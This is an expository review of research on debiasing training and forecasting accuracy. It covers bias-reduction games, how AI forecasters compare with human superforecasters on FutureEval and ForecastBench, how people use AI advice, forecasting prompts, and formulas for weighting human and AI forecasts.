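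Lehman and Nisbett (1990) followed undergraduates from their first year to their last. According to the review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, social science students improved at statistical reasoning more than students of the humanities or natural sciences did. Students choose their own subjects, so those who chose social science might have been readier to learn this kind of reasoning. General ability probably doesn't explain much of the improvement, because the correlation between improvement and college entrance test scores was only 0.16.

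### An hour with a game about bias

IARPA, which sponsored the forecasting tournament, also paid for training meant to reduce biases in intelligence analysis. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two computer games that took about an hour and two videos that took about half an hour. Each video explained three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering other explanations or looking up base rates. In the games, players investigated a crime and made decisions that tended to reveal the same biases. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and did practice problems with immediate feedback.

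One experiment covered three biases:

- confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes
- the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better
- the bias blind spot, which is thinking oneself less biased than other people

The other experiment covered anchoring on the first number one sees, assuming other people think and feel as one does, and judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. The researchers recruited people in Pittsburgh, randomly assigned them to the game or the video, and tested them before training, immediately afterwards, and online 8 or 12 weeks later.

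| Experiment | Training | People at once, later | Reduction in bias at once | Reduction later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation, attribution, blind spot | Game | 160, 130 | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| Confirmation, attribution, blind spot | Video | 83, 66 | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Anchoring, projection, resemblance | Game | 156, 126 | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Anchoring, projection, resemblance | Video | 82, 66 | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

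Most of the reduction lasted for two or three months, which is impressive for a single session. But neither experiment had an untrained group. The researchers used different versions of each test and varied their order, so people couldn't rely on remembering the answers, but they may have improved through familiarity with the type of question. Such gains can be considerable, as they were in Steib and colleagues' control group. About a fifth of the participants also didn't complete the later test, and those who did may have been more conscientious.

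The randomized comparison between the game and the video is more reliable. The game reduced overall bias more than the video did in both experiments, although the difference after 12 weeks was only marginally significant. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the game did better because it gave people personal feedback and practice. It also took twice as long as the video, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

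The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. Immediately after training, people who had watched a video did better on this test than people who had played a game. In the first experiment, the viewers scored 69 out of 100 and the players 59. Yet the viewers' own answers in that experiment remained more biased than the players', so being able to name a bias is evidently different from avoiding it.

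The researchers measured confirmation bias with six kinds of problem. The game taught only three, but players improved on all six. After eight weeks, they still had an improvement of 0.65 standard deviations on the kinds they had not practised and 0.24 on those they had. They had clearly learned more than the solutions to the practice problems, but this transfer was between written tests of the same bias.

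Judging by resemblance is the bias that matters most for forecasting because it leads people to neglect base rates. A forecaster may think a coup is likely because a country resembles those that typically have coups, without asking how many similar countries have none. Training reduced this bias by more than a standard deviation even when people were tested 12 weeks later, and by then the video was as effective as the game. Explaining the mistake and how to avoid it may be enough to reduce this bias, at least on written problems.

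### A business case that nobody announced

According to PsyPost, the US government has used the game about confirmation bias to train intelligence analysts. Analysts don't get a questionnaire about bias at work, though. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the game would affect a decision when people did not know they were being tested.

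The researchers offered the game to graduate business students at HEC Paris as free training in managerial decision-making. Before or after their session, the students worked on a business case in a regular class. Different staff ran the game and the class, and nobody told the students that the two were connected.

In the case, each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. Withdrawing carried a large and certain cost. A graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed showed no clear pattern by itself. Another graph showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Only students who compared the two would see that failure was almost certain in that day's cold weather. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

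Most students made the wrong choice, which was to race, whether or not they had played the training game. The share was 72.2 percent among the 108 who had not yet played and 58.8 percent among the 182 who had, so trained students were 19 percent less likely to choose wrongly. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave this figure as 29 percent, but the abstract on the journal's website now has the correct one.

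The trained students had played the game an average of 18 days before the case. Of those who played it no more than 11 days before, 57 percent chose to race, compared with 63 percent of those who played it at least six weeks before. This difference was not statistically significant, but the second group had only 57 students, so the study can't rule out that the effect faded.

Students picked their own sessions, so assignment was not random, and better decision-makers might have signed up for earlier ones. Trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of cognitive reflection, although the training may have caused that. Adjusting for this test, grades and work experience hardly changed the result, but the adjustments did not include which of three degree programmes a student was taking. The gap between trained and untrained students was also at least as large among those who played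 the game within a day of the case, just before or just after it. These two groups should have been otherwise similar, but the comparison had only 50 people in it. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

What the students had learned is less clear. If training had taught them to look for evidence against their first impression, they should have raised more objections to racing. Trained students wrote an average of 1.23 arguments against racing, compared with 1.08 among untrained students, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did write fewer arguments in favour (1.45 compared with 2.07). They paid no more attention than untrained students to temperature, the fact the right answer depended on.

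The students might have just become more cautious. Withdrawing was both the correct decision and the safe one, so it's hard to tell from this case whether training improved their reasoning or made them less willing to take risks. Training lowered students' confidence in their decisions by roughly 4 percentage points. The effect on the decision was still statistically significant after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for confidence, but only barely (p = 0.047). That adjustment doesn't rule out caution, because people can be sure of a decision and still dislike risk. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would have been a better check.

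### Recognising the test or changing the habit

Some psychologists doubt that bias training does much outside a test. According to Sellier and colleagues, Daniel Kahneman, who helped found the study of cognitive bias, thought that people can learn to recognise and correct a bias when something prompts them, but won't do so in ordinary life, where such prompts are missing. On this view, a written problem is itself a prompt, because trained readers who see a vivid description combined with a statistic can recognise which lesson to apply.

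*Debiasing System 1* (Boissin and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments showing how quickly people can learn to solve base-rate and conjunction problems. A typical base-rate problem might describe a group of 995 bank clerks and 5 stunt performers, and ask for the likely job of a randomly chosen member who is fearless. Most people first think of a stunt performer. But the odds start at 199 to 1 in favour of a clerk, so fearlessness would have to be more than 199 times as common among stunt performers for a stunt performer to be more likely. In a conjunction problem, people wrongly judge someone more likely to be a clerk who climbs mountains than to be a clerk.

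The researchers briefly explained the logic of the problems to some people, while a control group solved them without an explanation. Everyone first answered quickly, under time pressure and while holding something else in memory, and then answered again after taking time to think. After the explanation, most people got even the quick answer right, and the improvement lasted at least two months.

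This counts against the idea that training works only when people have time to check their answers. It doesn't answer Kahneman's objection, because people can also learn to recognise a type of question quickly. *Adieu Bias* (2024), which tested similar training among French speakers, acknowledges that some participants may have learned just from solving 48 problems in a row. It also cites evidence that telling people whether they are right or wrong does little to improve accuracy unless they learn how to find the correct answer.

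In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (2024), researchers taught high school students about causal illusions, which are beliefs that one thing causes another when the data show no connection. After six months, an unusually long follow-up, the training still reduced these illusions on a task with a different setting and content. But the new task had the same underlying structure as the old one, and the researchers expect the training to transfer only to tasks that share that structure.

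Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, set a stricter standard. They counted a result as transfer only if people behaved differently in a realistic situation outside the training, without knowing that anyone was measuring their bias. They counted it as retention only if the improvement lasted at least two weeks. They found 12 suitable articles, all of which measured retention, but only the racing study measured transfer.

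The evidence for retention is fairly consistent. Several of the articles came from other teams with their own games, and most found that the benefit of playing a game lasted about two or three months. But 11 of the 12 articles tested games or videos on largely the same biases. Ten of the 17 experiments in the review examined confirmation bias, while only one examined base-rate neglect and one overconfidence. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

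A more recent and much larger meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants in educational settings. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article about the review, the researchers call the effects modest even where training worked, and recommend plenty of practice with immediate feedback. Training on a range of biases helped students most, according to the University of Queensland (2025). That may favour broad courses like the Good Judgment Project's over lessons on a single mistake, but the trials measured resistance to bias, not forecasting accuracy.

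Kahneman's objection is too strong if it means that training never transfers. Neither the statistics students who answered a telephone survey about sport nor the business students had an obvious prompt to use their training. But both results have weaknesses that a randomised trial with an untrained group would avoid, and the telephone survey followed a whole course, not an hour's lesson. The evidence that people can keep a skill for two or three months is much stronger than the evidence that they will use it unprompted.

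### What a solved problem leaves out

A textbook problem about the warning system gives the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and makes it obvious that a warning is evidence. A forecaster who hears that soldiers have left their barracks has to recognize the news as evidence and find all three rates themselves.

If coups happen in 1 percent of country-years in one plausible reference class and 4 percent in another, a flag from the same warning system means a 7 percent chance of a coup using the first class and a 25 percent chance using the second. Someone who had learned the double tree perfectly could apply Bayes' rule correctly and get either answer, depending on which class they chose.

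The false-alarm rate may be harder to find than the base rate. Journalists and historians describe the troop movements that came before coups, but they have little reason to mention those that didn't lead to one. To estimate the rate, a forecaster would have to count troop movements in years without a coup. If troops move in 20 percent of those years instead of 10, the chance of a coup after a troop movement falls from 14 percent to about 7.5.

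Pieces of real evidence may also not be independent. Suppose a second, equally reliable warning system flags the same country. If its errors are unrelated to the first system's, the forecaster should multiply the odds by eight again, which raises the chance of a coup to 57 percent. If it only repeats the first system's output, the chance remains 14 percent, and multiplying again would count the same evidence twice. A person can make the same mistake by adjusting an AI's forecast for news that the AI has already taken into account.

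Some of these errors hurt accuracy more than others. In the earlier example, ignoring the warnings and always saying 2 percent scored 0.020 over the 1,000 country-years, on the 0-to-1 scale where lower is better. Using Bayes' rule with the right inputs scored 0.018. A forecaster who started from 1 percent or 4 percent instead of 2, but did everything else correctly, would score about 0.018 or 0.019, still slightly better than ignoring the warnings. A forecaster who counted the same warning twice would score about 0.038, nearly twice as bad as ignoring the warnings.

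A lesson in Bayes' rule can therefore prevent a serious mistake, confusing 80 percent with 14 percent, even if the forecaster's inputs are rough. A test that supplies the inputs can't show whether people who have had such a lesson avoid the mistake in practice. The Good Judgment Project's trials are still the main test of training on real questions, where forecasters had to find base rates and evidence for themselves. The gains in those trials were much smaller than those on written problems.

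## What AI advice does to people's forecasts

People can now have an AI find base rates and evidence for them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a commercial AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7 percent chance, in an answer that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A second company's AI gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Nobody can score those answers until 2040, but tournaments on questions that resolve sooner show how accurate such advice is likely to be.

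### Where AI forecasters stand

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI forecasting programs (bots) compete with ten professional forecasters (Pros). Metaculus chooses the Pros for their record on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. In spring 2026 both sides answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bot team was the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, so their scores against the Pros did not affect which bots were chosen. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

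For each question, Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the Pros give an event a 75 percent chance and the bots give it 60. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(60/75), or −22. If it doesn't, the bots had given that outcome 40 percent and the Pros only 25, so the bots score +47. Single questions vary so much that only an average over many of them means anything.

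The last column of the table shows each average converted back into a ratio. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82 percent of the probability that the Pros gave it, for example 57 percent when the Pros gave it 70 percent.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval | Bots' probability as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
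| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | just under 100% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval in the table is derived from its p-value (0.935). There was no detectable difference between the two teams, although the bots could have been about six points better or worse. Almost all of the improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The change from spring to summer was well within the range expected from chance (p = 0.784).

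Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine of the ten in spring. The teams probably tied anyway because taking the median helped the bots more. The Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments before settling on their own, so each Pro's forecast probably already contained much of what the others knew. The bots worked separately. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A person who consults an ordinary bot therefore gets noticeably worse advice than the headline result suggests.

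Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, concluded in July 2026 that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on it (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). A test of whether the leading system, from Cassi AI, differed from the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

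The institute generates the benchmark's "dataset" questions automatically from series such as share prices and interest rates, and takes the "market" questions from prediction platforms. AI systems caught up on the dataset questions in May 2026, unsurprisingly, since these reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

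The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises two further objections. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be answered from databases, like the dataset questions. The leading systems may also be copying market prices, as the institute found an earlier model had done. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the second objection still matters because a person who averages an AI's forecast with a market price gains nothing if the AI got its forecast from the market.

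In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, says that language models are now close to the best human forecasters, having argued a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville believes that people often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do. An AI can do in half an hour what would take a person a week, and can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. The Good Judgment Project also taught its forecasters to start by looking up those frequencies.

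### A helpful assistant and a deliberately bad one

The largest experiment on how a chatbot's advice affects forecasts took place in November 2023, when models were much weaker. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned each of 991 people one of three chatbots and asked them six forecasting questions that would resolve at the end of December.

The first chatbot was GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best models available. The researchers told it to act as a superforecaster, find reference classes, start from their base rates, adjust for current information and follow Tetlock's ten "commandments" of forecasting. The second was the same model, told to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group got an older, weaker model told not to make forecasts. Everyone had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the chatbot as much as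 they liked.

All six questions asked for a number rather than a probability, so the researchers scored each answer by its distance from the true figure, with lower scores being better. They trimmed the most extreme errors and, to make the questions comparable, divided the rest by the control group's standard deviation on each question.

| Question | Weak model (control) | Helpful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
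|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's network hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar-rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average of all six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

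The helpful assistant reduced the average error by 24 percent and the overconfident one by 28 percent. The difference between them was not significant.

The bitcoin question, about the network's hash rate (its computing power), had a large influence on this result. Many people may have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, a far smaller number. People with the overconfident assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be nearer the truth. Without this question, the helpful assistant reduced error by 41 percent and the overconfident one by 29 percent, a significant difference (p = 0.024). The researchers had not planned to leave the question out, and they call for a replication.

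People with the overconfident assistant gave better answers than people with the helpful one on Bitcoin, the transport index and flights. Yet when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the helpful one was more accurate on all six questions. Its forecast for flights was 4 percent too low, while the overconfident assistant's was 46 percent too high. Either people did not always copy the numbers they received, or the assistants gave different numbers in conversation.

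Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from access to a capable model that would discuss numbers, and good advice added a smaller and less certain amount. This may be because even a poor assistant can prevent absurd answers. Someone with no idea whether there are ten thousand or ten million flights can learn the rough scale from a forecast that is 46 percent too high. If that explains the gains, they may be smaller for probabilities, which can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand in the same way. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the experiment did not isolate the mechanism behind the gain.

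Everyone in the experiment had an AI assistant, so the experiment can't show that the assistants made people more accurate than they would have been alone. The researchers gave the control group a weak chatbot because people without one might have rushed through the questions. This chatbot refused to forecast, which could conceivably have distracted people, although the researchers doubt that AI assistance made anyone's forecasts worse overall. They found no sign that less skilled forecasters gained more than skilled ones, but they judged skill from three short questions, which is far too few to identify good forecasters.

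The advice affected groups differently from individuals. When many people forecast separately, their errors partly cancel out, and the median is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Errors that come from a shared adviser don't cancel. With the bitcoin question left out, the median answer had an average error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the helpful assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant nearly doubled the error of the group's median, even though it made the typical person more accurate. This evidence is fragile, because including the bitcoin question gives the overconfident assistant's group the best median.

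In an experiment by Fügener and colleagues, AI advice improved individuals' accuracy but could harm the crowd's accuracy (cited in Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*). An organisation that gives all its forecasters the same AI and then averages their forecasts should not treat those forecasts as independent opinions.

### Systems that combine forecasts as well as giving advice

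Earlier systems used statistical models instead of chatbots. SAGE, built for IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, had 1,085 users and 398 questions. It combined people's forecasts with those of models such as ARIMA, which extrapolates a series from its own past values. According to Schoenegger and colleagues, the hybrid system was more accurate than a human-only baseline. That comparison includes the benefit of the formula that combined the forecasts, so it overstates how much seeing machine forecasts helped the users themselves. However, SAGE's developers found that skilled forecasters who could see machine forecasts did better than those who saw only historical data.

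Chakravorti and colleagues also combined people with algorithms, but in prediction markets, where participants traded alongside software agents trained on 402 earlier replication studies. They bet on whether published findings in six fields would replicate. The mixed markets matched or beat agent-only markets in every field except marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so the exceptions could easily be luck. Participants influenced the price directly, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have responded to an AI's advice.

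### People who deferred, confirmed or questioned

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot from July 2026 that looked more closely at how people use AI advice. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put 78 of them into teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had one of four language models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team answered ten questions drawn from 30 live contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. Team members could discuss the questions but entered their own forecasts.

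Ming then sorted the 42 people who had AI by how they had used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little thought. "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made. "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. They typically explored what might make the forecast wrong while the model processed the data.

| Group | People | Mean Brier score (0 to 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
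| No AI | 35 | 0.147 | 0.144 to 0.150 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 | 0.097 to 0.110 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 | 0.206 to 0.427 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 | 0.035 to 0.041 |
| The four models alone, averaged | | 0.055 | |
| Market price | | 0.035 | |

The Validators scored worse than people without AI, and worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 percent. Ming thinks they used the model to reinforce their first opinion when they should have used it to challenge that opinion.

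These differences don't show that one way of using AI is better than another. Ming identified the styles afterwards instead of assigning them, and the people who became Cyborgs also scored higher on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity, perspective-taking and reasoning. They might have forecast better however they used the model. There were also only nine Cyborgs, who could have come from as few as three teams, and teammates answered the same questions and talked to one another.

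Comparing everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't avoids the problem of sorting people into styles afterwards. Weighting the three styles by the number of people in each gives an average score of 0.136 with AI, compared with 0.147 without it. That is an improvement of about 8 percent, but the Validators' scores were so scattered that it could easily be chance. The models alone averaged 0.055. If these figures are right, people with access to AI achieved only about an eighth of the improvement they could have achieved by copying its forecasts.

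There is some reason to doubt Ming's figures. In the summary, Ming describes the people who deferred as matching the model, but they scored 0.104, much worse than the model's 0.055. People who adopted its answers would be expected to score about the same. Ming also excluded one participant for a Brier score of −0.005, which is impossible for an average of squares and suggests a scoring error. The scores also vary too little. The interval for people without AI implies that their individual averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009, but with only ten questions each, luck alone should have produced a spread several times as large. Ming acknowledges that the variance is low and that it inflates some effect sizes.

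The Cyborgs may also have got their score simply by copying prices from Polymarket. Anyone who did this would have scored about 0.035, and the pilot's description mentions nothing to prevent it. Ming is preparing a larger, preregistered trial that will set when people forecast relative to the market and, where possible, assign how they use AI.

In a side experiment, Ming gave 30 more people a small model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Nine of them became Cyborgs, compared with nine of 42 in the main study, but chance could easily explain the difference. Those who would otherwise have deferred had no answers to copy and scored 0.149, no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction with the model at 1 or 2 out of 10.

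In another recent tournament, teams of people and AI again did no better than the best model alone, which fits the wider research on human-AI combinations. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and models to predict which of 30 technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The rank correlation between forecasts and results was between 0.04 and 0.45 for the human evaluators and 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

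### Comparing AI advice with an hour of training

Chang and colleagues found that the Good Judgment Project's course improved Brier scores by 6 to 12 percent. That range isn't directly comparable to the chatbots' 24 to 28 percent, because the two sets of figures measure different things.

| Comparison | What the percentage measures | Gain | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained forecasters, four seasons | Brier score | 6–12% | 0.28–0.60 |
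| Helpful assistant and weak model | Absolute error | 24% | 0.40 |
| Overconfident assistant and weak model | Absolute error | 28% | 0.48 |

The Brier score squares each error, which makes percentage improvements larger. If an assistant made every error 24 percent smaller, the squared errors would fall by 42 percent, because 0.76 × 0.76 is about 0.58. A 10 percent improvement in the Brier score means the typical error fell by only about 5 percent. Converting both results to the same kind of error would therefore make the chatbots' advantage look bigger.

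Other differences favour the chatbots. Their users were members of the public paid $5 to answer unfamiliar questions in one sitting. The tournament's volunteers were mostly graduates with months to look things up, so they had fewer large errors to correct. Much of a Brier score also comes from uncertainty that nobody could have resolved beforehand, so the same amount of help improves the score by a smaller percentage.

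The two effects are about the same size in standard deviations, but this doesn't show that they are equal. The chatbot experiment averaged only six questions per person and the tournament analysis more than 30, so luck makes the chatbots' effect look smaller by this measure.

People who used the chatbots had them open while they answered, and nobody tested them afterwards without one. Trained forecasters, by contrast, applied what they had learned for a season, though they could reread the material. AI advice has also improved greatly since 2023, whereas the training course was last revised more than a decade ago. Repeating the chatbot experiment with a current system would probably show a larger gain, if people took its advice.

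For most forecasters, the practical question is whether training still helps once they have an AI. Training might not help if its main effect is to make forecasts less erratic and a good AI's forecast already does that. But it might help more than before if people who understand base rates are better at noticing when the AI has chosen a bad reference class. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning people to receive training, an AI, both or neither. No such trial of forecasting seems to have appeared by December 2026.

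One obstacle is the number of people a trial would need. About 350 people give a trial a good chance of detecting a training effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Finding out whether access to AI halves that effect would take about 5,600, because the trial would have to estimate the small difference between the training effect with AI and the effect without it. None of the forecasting trials described so far has analysed that many people.

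### Giving the same lessons to the AI

Instead of training people, some researchers have added a sentence or two of forecasting advice to the AI's instructions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 such additions on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench with each addition, and again with a plain request for a probability. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. The table shows some of the additions that resemble lessons given to people, along with the two that worsened the forecasts most.

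| Added instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.4 |
| Reason in frequencies | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Carry out a premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Use several reference classes | −0.004 | 13.9 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
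| Propose, evaluate and select forecasts | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Starting from the base rate improved scores by about 5 percent, close to the improvement people got from the Good Judgment Project's course in its later years. But the researchers tested 37 additions, so a few were bound to look helpful by chance, and none of the improvements was significant after they allowed for this. The warning about overconfidence did not improve the models' scores or move their forecasts towards 50 percent, perhaps because their forecasts were already cautious. Friedman's two-minute warning, by contrast, lowered officials' average confidence by 5 points.

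Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their scores about 14 percent worse, a difference far too large to be luck. The models had only the question, with no news reports or records, so they may have had to invent the rates that a textbook problem would supply. The instruction also produced the most extreme forecasts of any, but extremeness alone doesn't explain the worse scores. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly improved their scores, even though it moved their forecasts almost as far from 50 percent as the "propose, evaluate and select" instruction did.

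In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested prompts that combined several instructions, along with prompts from earlier research. They also added two models built for longer reasoning, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved accuracy.

A prompt can seem to improve a model's forecasting when it hasn't. An older paper, *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), tested prompts based on superforecasters' methods on Google's PaLM 2 model. The basic version seemed successful, but the researchers traced this to the model's tendency to give low probabilities. Most forecasting questions resolve "no" (67 percent of the yes-or-no questions in FutureEval's spring tournament did), so a model that gives low probabilities to everything will seem more skilled than it is.

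Metaculus gives its own bots a prompt with some of the same advice as a forecasting course. It instructs them to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each outcome, and it tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Metaculus has kept this prompt largely the same since 2024, and the best bot using it fell from second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Other bot makers have overtaken it with programs that do more research and combine several forecasts.

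The choice of model and how long it reasons seem to matter more than the advice. With the same prompt and news service, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against Metaculus's other bots when set to reason at length and 4.6 at its standard setting. The version that reasoned longer did better in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared this way.

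## When adding a human improves an AI forecast

A person who forecasts less accurately than an AI can still improve its forecasts if the two make different mistakes. If the AI is 10 points too high and the person is 10 points too low, their average is exactly right, but if both are too high, the average is too high as well. The person's forecast should get more weight when it is more accurate and when its errors are less like the AI's.

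### The best weight for each forecast

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, credits Bates and Granger with working out the best weights for a pair of forecasts in 1969. An error here is the gap between a forecast and the true probability. Let A be the variance of the AI's errors, H the variance of the human's, and C their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to miss in the same direction. If the human gets a weight of w and the AI gets the rest, the variance of the combined forecast's errors is

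w²H + (1 − w)²A + 2w(1 − w)C

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (A − C) / (A + H − 2C)

The combined variance is then (AH − C²) / (A + H − 2C).

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula, assuming that neither forecaster is biased, the variances and the covariance stay constant, and the weight lies between 0 and 1. The formula minimises squared error, which the Brier score also measures.

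Suppose the AI's forecasts are typically 10 percentage points from the true probability and the person's are 15 points away. If the AI's error variance is scaled to 1, the person's is 1.5 squared, or 2.25. If the covariance of their errors is 0.6, a correlation of 0.4, the person's forecast gets a weight of 0.4/2.05, or about 0.20, and the combined variance is 0.922. The typical error falls from 10 points to 9.6.

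A simple average would have a variance of 1.11, which is higher than the AI's alone. In this example, any weight on the person above 0.39 makes the combined forecast worse than the AI's.

The table shows what happens if training changes the person's errors, and what happens if an untrained person shares more of the AI's.

| Person paired with the AI | Human variance | Covariance | Best weight on the human | Combined variance |
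|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.922 |
| Trained, with less independent noise | 2.025 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.912 |
| Trained, with fewer errors shared with the AI | 2.025 | 0.375 | 0.27 | 0.828 |
| Untrained, sharing more of the AI's errors | 2.25 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.000 |

In the second row, training removes 10 percent of the person's variance, all of it noise unrelated to the AI's errors. The combination improves by only about 1 percent, because the person's forecast has a weight of one fifth and its variance is multiplied by the square of that weight. In the third row, training removes the same amount of variance, but from errors the person used to share with the AI, perhaps by teaching them to check a source that the AI misreads. The combination improves by 10 percent.

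The person in the last row adds nothing, because the covariance exceeds the AI's variance of 1. Removing this person's independent noise wouldn't justify giving them any weight, because it doesn't change the covariance. A human helps only if the correlation between the two sets of errors is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the human's, which is two thirds in this example.

This is discouraging for existing courses, since Satopää and colleagues found that the tournament training mainly reduced noise. Training helps a combined forecast most when it gives people information the AI lacks or leads them to make errors the AI doesn't share. However, some of the noise in the tournament may have been correlated with the errors an AI would make. If alarming headlines sway both people and AI, teaching people to discount them would also reduce the covariance between their errors.

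The gains are small. One unit of variance in the example is 0.01 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, so adding the untrained person improves the score by about 0.0008, and reducing their noise improves it by another 0.0001.

An organisation also has to estimate the weight from past questions. Researchers have often found that fitted weights do no better than a simple average, which they call the forecast combination puzzle. In one set of simulations by Frazier and colleagues, the best weight was 0.25, but a test with fewer than 1,000 observations had less than an even chance of showing that fitted weights beat equal ones. A firm with 100 resolved questions can't estimate its weight precisely. It may still be able to tell that the AI is much more accurate than its staff, and if so, equal weights are a poor default.

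### When the person has the last word

The formula assumes that someone calculates the average, but more often a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together.

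| Comparison | Difference (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination and the better partner, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Combination and people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

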